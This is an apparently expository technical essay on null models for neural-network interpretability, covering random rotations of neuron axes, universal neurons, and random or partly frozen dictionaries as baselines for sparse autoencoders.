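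The sparsity this rule produces also needs a baseline. For a long vector of independent Gaussian numbers, $p = 0.5$ removes 76% of the entries, because the largest 24% account for half of the total. A model that tolerates this much sparsity therefore need not have activity any sparser than Gaussian noise. Szatkowski and colleagues found that a layer's inputs tolerated about as much sparsity as its gates, although only the gates had just passed through a nonlinearity that shrinks values. Critical sparsity can't be compared with that of an untrained network, because such a network has no accuracy to lose.

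Researchers are still looking for the cause of activation sparsity. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) links it to solutions at which small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The measurements on Nemotron-H, Gemma, Llama and Qwen all come from models trained on real text, so they can't show how much of the sparsity, or its increase with size, depends on learning language. For a language model, the equivalent of Li and colleagues' random labels would be to keep the text as input but permute the next tokens the model has to predict.

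## Random directions and rotated axes

Scoring neurons one at a time makes sense only if neurons are better directions to score than others in the same activation space. We can test this by computing the same scores along a randomly rotated set of perpendicular axes. If the rotated axes score as high as the neurons, the score reflects the layer as a whole, and there is no reason to attribute it to individual neurons.

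### Drawing the rotation

For a layer of width $n$, the Gram–Schmidt procedure turns an $n \times n$ matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers into a random set of perpendicular axes. It subtracts from each column the parts that lie along the earlier columns, then scales what remains to length 1. Suppose the columns are (3, 4) and (1, 0). The first becomes (0.6, 0.8). The second has a component of 0.6 along it, so subtraction leaves (0.64, −0.48), which becomes (0.8, −0.6). All orientations are equally likely because the Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction. Half of all draws, including this example, contain a reflection. Reversing one axis removes it, here by changing the second to (−0.8, 0.6).

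If only the first neuron is active, with a value of 5, the activity along the new axes is 3 and −4. Rotated activity is often negative, so the class selectivity index can't be used. It is also almost never exactly zero, so L0 counts nearly every rotated axis as active, and a ReLU layer appears sparser than its rotations whether or not it has been trained. Kurtosis, correlation and the share of variance explained by class have neither problem.

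### Why most directions look Gaussian

A neuron that fires rarely and strongly has high kurtosis. Activity along a random direction is a weighted sum over many neurons, and sums of many small contributions tend towards a Gaussian, whose excess kurtosis is zero. If the neurons are independent and have the same variance and the same excess kurtosis $\kappa$, the excess kurtosis along a unit vector $w$ is

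$$\kappa \sum_i w_i^4,$$

or $\kappa$ times the inverse participation ratio (IPR) of the direction. A neuron axis has an IPR of 1. For an evenly drawn direction the IPR averages $3/(n+2)$, so in a layer of 256 neurons with an excess kurtosis of 50, a random direction scores only about 0.6.

Real neurons are not independent, but Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1984 that projections onto random directions can look Gaussian without independence. The projection of a fixed data point onto a random direction is the point's length times one coordinate of a random unit vector. When the number of dimensions $n$ is large, that coordinate is approximately Gaussian with variance $1/n$, a fact that *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (2018) also uses. If the data points have about the same length and are nearly at right angles to each other,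 their projections onto a single direction behave like independent draws from the same Gaussian. A histogram of the projections then looks Gaussian along almost any direction, whatever other structure the data have.

The condition on length matters in practice. If half the points are twice as long as the rest, the projections follow a mixture of a narrow Gaussian and a wide one, with an excess kurtosis of about 1.1. Measuring the baseline excess kurtosis is therefore safer than assuming it is zero.

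The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special even without training, so beating this baseline does not show that training made them special. In an untrained layer whose neurons receive Gaussian input, each neuron's activity has an excess kurtosis of 2.4, by direct calculation, while activity along a random direction in a wide layer of independent neurons has an excess kurtosis near zero. Attributing the effect to training also requires rotating an untrained network and comparing the gap between neuron axes and random directions in the two networks.

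### Directions that follow the activity

Drawing a direction uniformly at random doesn't account for the directions in which the activations vary most. The alternative is to draw a Gaussian vector with the same covariance as the activations and scale it to length 1. One can do this without computing the covariance by subtracting the mean from the recorded activation vectors, multiplying each by its own random Gaussian number, adding them up, and scaling the sum to length 1.

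The choice between uniform and covariance-matched draws matters greatly in transformers. *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?* (Robinson and Bonner, 2025) mentions earlier reports that certain dimensions between transformer layers have very large activations. Suppose that one of 1,000 dimensions has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have 1. Two directions drawn uniformly typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.03 or less. Two directions drawn with the covariance of the activity mostly point along the large dimension, so their median absolute cosine is about 0.7. If a researcher estimates two concept directions from such activations and finds a cosine of 0.7, the result looks significant against the uniform baseline, even though unrelated directions drawn with the matching covariance are often this closely aligned.

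Covariance matching suits directions derived from activity, such as a probe or a difference between class means. Testing the neuron axes still requires a rotation, which the large dimension also distorts. In this example, the variance along a uniformly random direction averages 11, of which 10 comes from the large dimension, so activity along most rotated axes largely reflects that dimension. Dividing each neuron's activity by its standard deviation before rotating avoids this.

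### Counting concept detectors

The best-known use of the control is in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). Earlier work had reported that random combinations of high-level units were as interpretable as the units themselves. *Network Dissection* treated this as the default hypothesis, with the alternative being that training converges on a special set of axes.

Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) uses images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit of a convolutional network, it selects the 0.5% of image locations with the highest activity and compares this region with each concept's region. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A unit counts as a detector for its best concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. A region that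 covers 0.5% of the images and is unrelated to a concept has an expected IoU of at most about 0.005, so the threshold is well above chance for any one concept, although taking the best of 1,197 narrows the margin. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

When Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classified scenes, the number of different concepts fell by 80%. Partial rotations also reduced the number, and larger rotations reduced it more. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it by multiplying by the inverse matrix.

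In the longer *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked this by retraining the top layers. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% on the original axes and to 51.7% on rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times each on a scene network and an object network, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

Batch normalisation considerably reduced the number of detectors while accuracy stayed about the same, at 50.5% against 50.0%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the axes rotate more easily during training. Morcos and colleagues found that it lowers class selectivity but raises mutual information, which would fit this explanation, though neither result tests it directly.

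### Neurons that recur across networks

If neuron axes are special, networks trained from different random starting points might develop some of the same neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. They recorded activity on 100 million tokens and correlated each neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four.

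The highest of tens of thousands of correlations will be well above zero even if no neuron has a true counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues therefore multiplied the activity in each layer of the other copies by a random Gaussian matrix and searched again for the best match. Their *excess correlation* is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right),$$

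where $m$ runs over the four other copies, $\rho$ is a correlation with a neuron and $\bar\rho$ is a correlation with a rotated direction. Both terms include the search for the best match. The Gaussian matrix is only approximately a rotation, because they did not make its rows perpendicular. That hardly matters here. Each row is still an evenly drawn direction, and correlation ignores its length.

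In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5, a threshold that Gurnee and colleagues admit is arbitrary. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160m, and it was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. These universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, and their activations before the nonlinearity had high skew and kurtosis. Many had simple descriptions, such as responding to one word or to a comma just before the current token. The other neurons usually had skew and excess kurtosis near 0, like a Gaussian, so by these two statistics most neurons in the models look like random directions.

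A later study of five GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal later in training. Silencing universal neurons significantly increased the loss, so they matter to the model's predictions.

### Between a random rotation and principal components

A gap between neurons and random directions is hard to judge without knowing how large it could be. Robinson and Bonner add a second reference point, the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the activity's variance they carry. They used the activity of vision networks to predict brain scans of one person looking at photographs. For the neuron axes, random rotations and principal components, they fitted a regression, kept a given percentage of the dimensions, choosing those with the largest coefficients, then refitted it and measured how well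 it predicted the scans. The three sets of axes predict equally well when all dimensions are included, but when only a few are kept, a set predicts better if the useful activity lies in a few of its dimensions.

Their specialisation score compares the gaps between the resulting curves:

$$\frac{\text{neurons} - \text{random rotation}}{\text{principal components} - \text{random rotation}} .$$

The score is 0 if neurons do no better than random directions and 1 if they do as well as principal components. Neurons in some networks did little better than random directions, while those in some transformers matched the principal components, even though the transformers' layer outputs pass through no nonlinearity. For the same transformer architecture, the score was higher after training on images with captions, or on images without labels, than after ordinary training on image classes. Neurons can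 therefore do better than random directions without a ReLU, and architecture alone does not determine whether they do. One leading explanation is that the optimiser keeps a separate running average for each weight, and so treats the neuron axes differently from other directions.

However, a score near 1 can come from a few dimensions that are far larger than the rest, even if few neurons are specialised. These dimensions carry most of the variance, so the leading principal components nearly coincide with the corresponding neurons. Robinson and Bonner rightly cite the large dimensions as a sign of special axes, but such axes may have little to do with selectivity for concepts. The results also come from a single person's scans, with error bars based on ten rotations.

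### Randomising weights within blocks

In small networks, one can randomise the weight directions instead of the activity axes. Abedsoltan and colleagues did this in August 2026 for their specialisation score $S$, which is the cosine of the angle between a neuron's weight vector and the nearest cluster's plane.

The paper's main experiment has 25 clusters in 60 dimensions. The first 25 coordinates identify the cluster. Each cluster has a mean of 1 in its own coordinate and 0 in the other 24, with noise of standard deviation 0.125. Each of the next 25 coordinates determines the correct output for one cluster, through a quadratic, cubic, sine or hyperbolic tangent function. The last ten are irrelevant. Each network has one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and was trained on 500,000 examples, with three runs for each of four activation functions: ReLU, its smooth relative GELU, and the gated functions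 ReGLU and SwiGLU. A gated neuron passes one weighted sum through a nonlinearity and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. It counts as specialised only if both sets of weights align with the same cluster.

The analysis includes only active neurons, the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of total importance. For an ordinary neuron, importance is the length of its input weight vector times the size of its output weight. The monosemanticity score $M$ is the share of a neuron's activation energy that comes from its own cluster, and it covers only neurons with $S \ge 0.9$. The values are means and standard deviations over three runs.

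| Activation function | Active neurons | $S \ge 0.9$ (% of active) | Mean $M$ of specialised neurons | $M > 0.5$ (% of specialised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 ± 30 | 15.71 ± 0.66 | 0.654 ± 0.012 | 65.74 ± 1.69 |
| GELU | 431 ± 19 | 77.66 ± 0.49 | 0.442 ± 0.014 | 45.74 ± 2.02 |
| ReGLU | 406 ± 3 | 44.30 ± 0.69 | 0.945 ± 0.006 | 95.57 ± 1.04 |
| SwiGLU | 249 ± 16 | 57.68 ± 4.90 | 0.665 ± 0.009 | 71.80 ± 2.72 |
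| Baseline | – | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

The percentages depend heavily on how many neurons count as active. ReLU has the lowest share of specialised neurons but the largest number, about 609, compared with 335 for GELU, 180 for ReGLU and 144 for SwiGLU.

For the baseline of $S$, Abedsoltan and colleagues split each neuron's weights into the block that identifies clusters, the block that determines outputs, and the irrelevant block. They randomised the direction of the weights within each of the first two blocks, kept each block's length, and left the irrelevant weights unchanged. This preserves how training distributed weight across the blocks and removes only the match with a particular cluster. Drawing directions evenly in 60 dimensions would give a much lower baseline. By calculation, about 0.000008% of such directions would reach $S = 0.7$ for one of the 25 clusters, whereas the matched baseline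 for ReLU is 0.0169%, about 2,000 times higher.

They made 5,000 such draws for each trained network and repeated the test in two harder designs, both with 50 clusters in 40 dimensions. The clusters' means and predictive directions overlap. The output within a cluster depends on one direction in the second design and on three directions in the third. The table gives the percentage of active neurons that reach each threshold.

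| Design | Activation function | $S \ge 0.7$, trained | $S \ge 0.7$, random | $S \ge 0.9$, trained | $S \ge 0.9$, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 clusters, separate axes | ReLU | 32.36 | 0.0169 | 15.71 | 0 |
| | GELU | 87.56 | 0.0682 | 77.66 | 0 |
| | ReGLU | 47.49 | 0 | 44.30 | 0 |
| | SwiGLU | 63.67 | 0 | 57.68 | 0 |
| 50 clusters, one direction each | ReLU | 32.48 | 0.9316 | 22.19 | 0.00002 |
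| | GELU | 95.69 | 0.9390 | 74.59 | 0 |
| | ReGLU | 81.51 | 0.0002 | 75.25 | 0 |
| | SwiGLU | 54.81 | 0.0002 | 39.89 | 0 |
| 50 clusters, three directions each | ReLU | 29.04 | 1.0778 | 24.28 | 0.000004 |
| | GELU | 85.39 | 1.0618 | 70.64 | 0.00002 |
| | ReGLU | 98.19 | 0.0066 | 95.18 | 0 |
| | SwiGLU | 87.17 | 0.0047 | 63.08 | 0 |

No draw matched its trained network in any of the 72 comparisons (three designs, four activation functions, three runs and two thresholds). Each p-value is therefore 1/5001, or 0.0002, which is still 0.014 after multiplying by 72 to correct for the number of tests. The effect sizes are even stronger evidence that the weights align with clusters.

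The baseline of 0.04 for monosemanticity is a much weaker control. It is 1/25, the value for a neuron that fires equally on all clusters, and Abedsoltan and colleagues did not obtain it by randomising neurons. But $M$ covers only neurons whose weights already point to a cluster, and many of those would fire more on that cluster anyway. With the noise levels of the first design, a ReLU neuron with no bias, a weight of 0.6 on the cluster's mean and 0.8 on its predictive direction has an $M$ of 0.11. Swapping the two weights raises it to 0.18. The observed means, from 0.44 to 0.95, are still higher, so the finding probably stands, but the mean for GELU is only 2.5 to 4 times these values, compared with 11 times the 0.04 baseline. A better control would randomise each neuron's weights, keep its bias, and recompute $M$ for whichever cluster then fits best. Keeping the bias is necessary because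 a neuron that rarely fires can concentrate its activity on one cluster by chance.

### Do selectivity profiles cluster?

Neurons can also be special as a group if they fall into distinct types. Neuroscientists have long known that some neurons respond to mixtures of task variables. This property is called mixed selectivity, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares it to polysemanticity. Neuroscientists disagree about whether these mixtures form a continuum or a few categories.

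The PAIRS test (projection angle index of response similarity) describes each neuron by a list of its responses under different conditions and reduces the lists to a few principal components. It then measures the angle between each neuron's profile and those of its $k$ nearest neighbours. Small angles suggest clusters. With $\theta$ for the median angle, the index is

$$\frac{\theta_{\text{random}} - \theta_{\text{data}}}{\theta_{\text{random}}} .$$

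*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* applied the index to 2,380 cells in eight dimensions and compared them with 10,000 matrices of Gaussian random numbers. The index was between 0.67 and 0.70 for every $k$ from 2 to 39, so the angles between neighbouring cells were about a third as large as in the random data. *Sequence Learning Induces Selectivity to Multiple Task Parameters in Mouse Somatosensory Cortex* also found that cells in trained mice had more similar profiles than those in any of 10,000 random populations.

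Plain Gaussian numbers are a poor null model if the profiles vary much more along one component than along the others. Most profiles then point roughly along that component, in either direction, so neighbours form small angles even in a smooth continuum. The newer version, ePAIRS, draws the random population from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the data. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* used ePAIRS with 26 components that captured 98% of the variance in activity over time. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* used three neighbours for each neuron and compared the real and simulated angles with a rank-sum test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to be larger than the other.

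The null model in ePAIRS is close to a random rotation. Rotating the neuron axes preserves the covariance across conditions and replaces each profile with a weighted sum of all the profiles, which is approximately Gaussian in a large population. A significant result therefore means that the neurons differ from random mixtures of their own profiles. A continuum of profiles that is far from Gaussian, or a few near-duplicate neurons, could also produce small angles, so the result does not prove that there are separate types. The rank-sum test also treats the angles as independent, although two neurons that are each other's neighbours share an angle. Ranking the real median among the medians of many simulated populations avoids that assumption.

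### When a rotated axis has a meaning

Suppose one neuron responds to cats and another to dogs. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives their sum, which responds to either pet, and their difference, which separates cats from dogs. Both new directions have a clear meaning, so one could object that rotated axes are not a proper null model.

The test works even if the rotated axes are meaningful, because it measures their score instead of assuming it is zero. If both sets of axes score highly, the control refutes the claim that neurons are special, but neurons may still represent something. The pets example is also unusual in having rotated axes that are easy to name. With 256 neurons, a random direction mixes all of them, and few such mixtures match anything a person would name.

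About a fifth of the detected concepts in *Network Dissection* survived the rotation. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated direction whose most activating image patches consistently contain heads. These patches look as consistent as a neuron's, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit, so a handful of top examples can make a direction look cleaner than it is. Some surviving detectors may also owe their scores largely to a single neuron. The largest component of a random direction in 256 dimensions is typically about 0.19, and if the neuron on that axis fires rarely but very strongly, it can dominate the top 0.5% of activity used to compute the score.

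A more serious limitation is that the layer may have meaningful directions that don't align with the neuron axes and are too rare for a random draw to find. Neurons could then score higher than every random rotation tested and still be far worse than the layer's best directions. Gurnee and colleagues concluded from the small share of universal neurons that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour. Finding a better unit requires a search for directions, and that search needs its own baseline. A rotation cannot serve as the baseline for a dictionary of directions, because it gives only as many directions as there are neurons, all at right angles.

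## Random dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs its own control for two reasons. Its training imposes sparsity, so we can learn nothing about the network from finding that few latents are active. Its dictionary is also so large that some directions will lie near any given concept by chance.

### Imposed sparsity

Researchers choose the L0 of TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest latents, so they have the same L0 on English text, Gaussian noise and the activity of an untrained network. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest latents across a batch of inputs, which fixes the average L0. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and researchers train them towards a target L0.

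L0 is informative when the penalty on activity is fixed and L0 is free to vary. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) used this setup with two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Every SAE had the same penalty on the sum of its latents, but some were trained with their dictionaries frozen at their random initial values.

| Encoder and layer | Latents | Active latents, learned dictionary | Active latents, random dictionary | Unexplained variance, learned | Unexplained variance, random |
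|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 1,177 | 10.5% | 18.5% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 929 | 9.6% | 14.0% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 389 | 4.5% | 10.7% |

The random dictionaries needed two to five times as many active latents and still reconstructed the activity less accurately. For the last row, Li also trained SAEs on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activity. These SAEs used 376 active latents and left 7.4% of the variance unexplained. The real activity therefore has a sparser description than its covariance alone would allow, which no L0 chosen in advance could have shown.

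### How close a random direction comes

On artificial data, where the true features are known, researchers often score a dictionary by its *mean maximum cosine similarity*. This is the highest cosine between a true feature and any direction in the dictionary, averaged over all the true features, and it is not zero for a random dictionary.

In $n$ dimensions, the cosine between a fixed feature and a random direction has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. The largest cosine among $m$ random directions is therefore about $e_m/\sqrt n$, where $e_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ standard Gaussian draws. For 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, this is $3.56/10 = 0.36$. The exact distribution gives 0.35 because its tails are slightly thinner than a Gaussian's. For 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the approximation gives $4.3/48 = 0.09$.

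A simple upper bound avoids having to look up $e_m$. If $c_1, \dots, c_m$ are the cosines, then for any $t > 0$

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_j c_j]} \le \sum_{j=1}^m \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t c_j}\right] \le m\, e^{t^2/2n} .$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_j c_j] \le (\ln m)/t + t/2n$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2n\ln m}$, where it equals

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}} .$$

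This gives 0.40 for the smaller dictionary and 0.10 for the larger one, slightly above the actual values.

Even a cosine of 0.09 can help to identify a concept. Suppose that texts in two languages differ by ten standard deviations along one direction in 2,304 dimensions, do not differ in any orthogonal direction, and vary equally in all directions. A classifier that uses this direction is almost always right. Its accuracy would be about 53% with a typical random direction, but about 67% with the best of 73,728 random directions.

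Random dictionaries also score above zero on other matching measures. In a small artificial test in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), a random dictionary started with a matching score of 0.30, and the dictionary of a trained TopK SAE started with 0.87. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained from different random seeds. It reports that, with limited training, the similarity between two such dictionaries can be within 1.5% of the value for random ones, even when reconstruction already seems to have stopped improving. Longer training made the dictionaries more similar.

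High cosines do not guarantee that the latents respond to the right inputs, because the cosine compares only dictionary directions, while the encoder determines when a latent fires (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, 2026). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy experiment with 22 features that each had a match with a cosine above 0.90. The matching latent never fired on its feature for two of the 22 features in a well-trained SAE, and for up to 17 in a degraded SAE.

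### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 true features at random in 100 dimensions and built each data point as a weighted sum of about 20 of them. In one version, every feature was active on one in 160 data points. In the other, the rates ranged from about one in 300,000 to one in 16, since real features also vary widely in frequency. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of true features and the average number active per data point. A feature counted as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

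When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size) explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found three, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were more common than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

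TopK's success shows that the features could be found from the data, at least when they were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on the number of active features per input allows fewer other solutions. The advantage did not carry over to a real language model, where partly random versions of TopK again performed nearly as well as the fully trained one.

All of these SAEs did better than chance. A random dictionary would have an average best cosine of 0.35, and the probability that it reaches 0.8 for even one of the 3,200 features is less than one in a million. The 7–9% of features that three of the architectures recovered is therefore far more than chance would produce. However, the test shows that good reconstruction does not imply correct features.

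A rough calculation suggests why that inference fails. Suppose we rebuild a data point from 3,200 random directions, each time adding the direction closest to the remainder. If the cosine between the two is 0.35, one step removes $0.35^2 = 12\%$ of the remaining squared length, and twenty such steps would leave $0.88^{20} = 8\%$. Later steps would do somewhat worse, but the reconstruction would still be better than the trained SAEs' without using any true features. An ordinary SAE encoder cannot search like this because it computes all its latents at once. Some SAEs have encoders that search step by step, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found that these reconstruct well but recover features poorly because they exploit overlaps between the true directions.

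The artificial features in Korznikov and colleagues' own data were independent of each other. They list this as a limitation and therefore repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. With 20 active latents, the mean maximum cosine similarity was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. SynthSAEBench features have 768 dimensions, so by the formula above a random dictionary would score about 0.14. Even Matryoshka's score is more than twice that, although the same score would be slightly below chance in 100 dimensions.

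### Freezing part of the SAE

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that are partly random:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps its random dictionary directions throughout training. The encoder, thresholds and biases still learn.
- The *frozen encoder* keeps the random directions that determine how strongly each latent responds to an input. The thresholds and the dictionary still learn.
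- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts with a random dictionary and may change it, but every direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting position.

They trained these on 500 million tokens of web text, using activity from two layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B. Each dictionary had 32 times as many directions as its layer had dimensions, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The table gives means over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. The frozen decoder started from directions with the covariance of the real activity, and the other two started from evenly drawn directions, because these choices generally worked best.

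| Model and layer | Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12 | Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Gemma, layer 19 | Fully trained | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.900 | 0.512 |
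| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.823 | 0.509 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.555 | 0.730 | 0.818 | 0.493 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.812 | 0.492 |
| Llama, layer 16 | Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.874 | 0.533 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.491 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.492 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline matches them on all three. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder baseline, which does clearly worse on editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen one, which does clearly worse on probing.

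**Reconstruction.** The fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance than the partly random versions in all 30 comparisons, which covered two architectures, three layers and five such versions (the frozen decoder and frozen encoder each had two kinds of starting directions). On layer 12 of Gemma, the soft-frozen decoder left 45% more variance unexplained than the fully trained SAE, and the frozen decoder left nearly three times as much. Reconstruction therefore does reflect learning, but a random dictionary still explained 57% of the variance, so a figure like that does not by itself show that a dictionary was learned.

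Korznikov and colleagues tested automatic interpretation by running the detection test on 200 latents, with 100 passages for each. Half of the passages activated the latent, so guessing gives 0.5. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so the average can be at most about 0.79, which would require those latents to score 1 and the rest to score 0.7.

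**Sparse probing.** Guessing scores 0.5 here too. On layer 12, the frozen decoder came within 0.03 of the fully trained SAE with a one-latent probe. A standard 95% interval for this gap, calculated from the spread over three seeds, runs from about −0.02 to 0.08, so the experiment shows neither a difference nor a match. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of the 30 comparisons that used one latent. With five latents, it misclassified 10% of examples from layer 19, compared with about 18% for the soft-frozen and frozen decoders.

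Korznikov and colleagues argue that a large dictionary inflates probing scores, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept. This is plausible, but the frozen decoder tests it only indirectly. Probing and automatic interpretation use only the activity of the latents, which comes from the encoder, and the encoder is still trained in this baseline. The frozen encoder is the more direct control for both scores, and it does worse than the frozen decoder on layer 12.

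RAVEL tests causal editing. For example, it takes a prompt about Paris and replaces some latents with their values for Tokyo. A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language Parisians speak as French. The score averages *cause* (whether the intended fact changes) and *isolation* (whether other facts stay the same). An edit with no effect would get 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, an average of 0.5.

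All the scores on layer 19 and on Llama are close to this value. One frozen-decoder JumpReLU SAE on Llama failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring 0.500 on probing, but it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. The test can barely distinguish a good SAE from a useless one at these two sites, so similar scores there are weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

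Only layer 12 of Gemma gives clear results. There, the fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above 0.5, the soft-frozen decoder 0.23, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder 0.05. Of the three baselines, only the soft-frozen decoder, in which both the encoder and the dictionary can change, matches full training.

### What a soft-frozen direction can learn

Korznikov and colleagues regard the soft-frozen decoder as nearly random. They chose it because, in ordinary training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the training steps, when most of its dictionary directions were still close to their starting positions. By the end of training it explained 86%. They suggest that SAEs achieve most of their reconstruction through small adjustments to random directions, which they call lazy training.

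They support this with a calculation. A soft-frozen dictionary can represent a feature exactly only if the feature has a cosine of at least 0.8 with one of the starting directions. For a given feature in 2,304 dimensions, the probability of this is at most

$$73{,}728 \times e^{-2304 \times 0.8^2/2} \approx 5 \times 10^{-316} .$$

They conclude that the dictionary is very unlikely to align with real features beyond chance.

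The calculation is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because a direction can align with a feature partially. A unit vector $d$ with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction $r$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is a unit vector at right angles to $r$. The constraint does not restrict $u$ at all, so training can choose it freely. If a feature has a cosine of $c$ with the starting direction, the trained direction can reach a cosine of

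$$0.8c + 0.6\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

with the feature. For the best of 73,728 random starting directions, $c$ is about 0.09, which gives 0.67. Even a direction that starts at right angles to the feature can reach 0.6, or about 29 standard deviations of the cosine between random directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits on layer 12 of Gemma. The table also gives the cosine that the formula allows and the results for the frozen decoder with the same evenly drawn starting directions.

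| Required cosine with start | Length of free part | Best possible cosine with a feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | – | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

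They take the fairly stable probing and editing scores between 0.80 and 0.95 as evidence that these tests don't require learned directions. But explained variance and causal editing scores drop most between 0.95 and 1, where the directions become completely fixed. A free part of length 0.31 accounts for most of the difference between a random dictionary and a fully trained one on both measures. Probing scores show no such drop, as expected, because probing does not use the dictionary directions.

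The soft-frozen decoder is therefore a poor null model for the claim that SAEs learn meaningful directions, because it keeps much of the property that a null model should remove. One could test this by subtracting each direction's component along its starting direction and comparing the remainders across SAEs with different random starts. If the remainders matched more closely than random directions do, the baseline would have learned features.

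### Objections and further tests

Korznikov and colleagues consider the objection that scoring latents individually is unfair if an SAE represents concepts through groups of latents. They reply that people label and edit individual latents, and that even with five latents the best partly random version scored only 3.0–7.9% lower. But these are percentages of the whole score, and more than half of that score comes from guessing.

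They also say that they tested only standard SAEs, have not confirmed how the frozen versions work, and are criticising evaluation methods rather than SAEs in general. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new kind of SAE and comparing them on each score separately. Other researchers have begun to use the control. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, includes a frozen decoder in its comparison of reconstruction methods.

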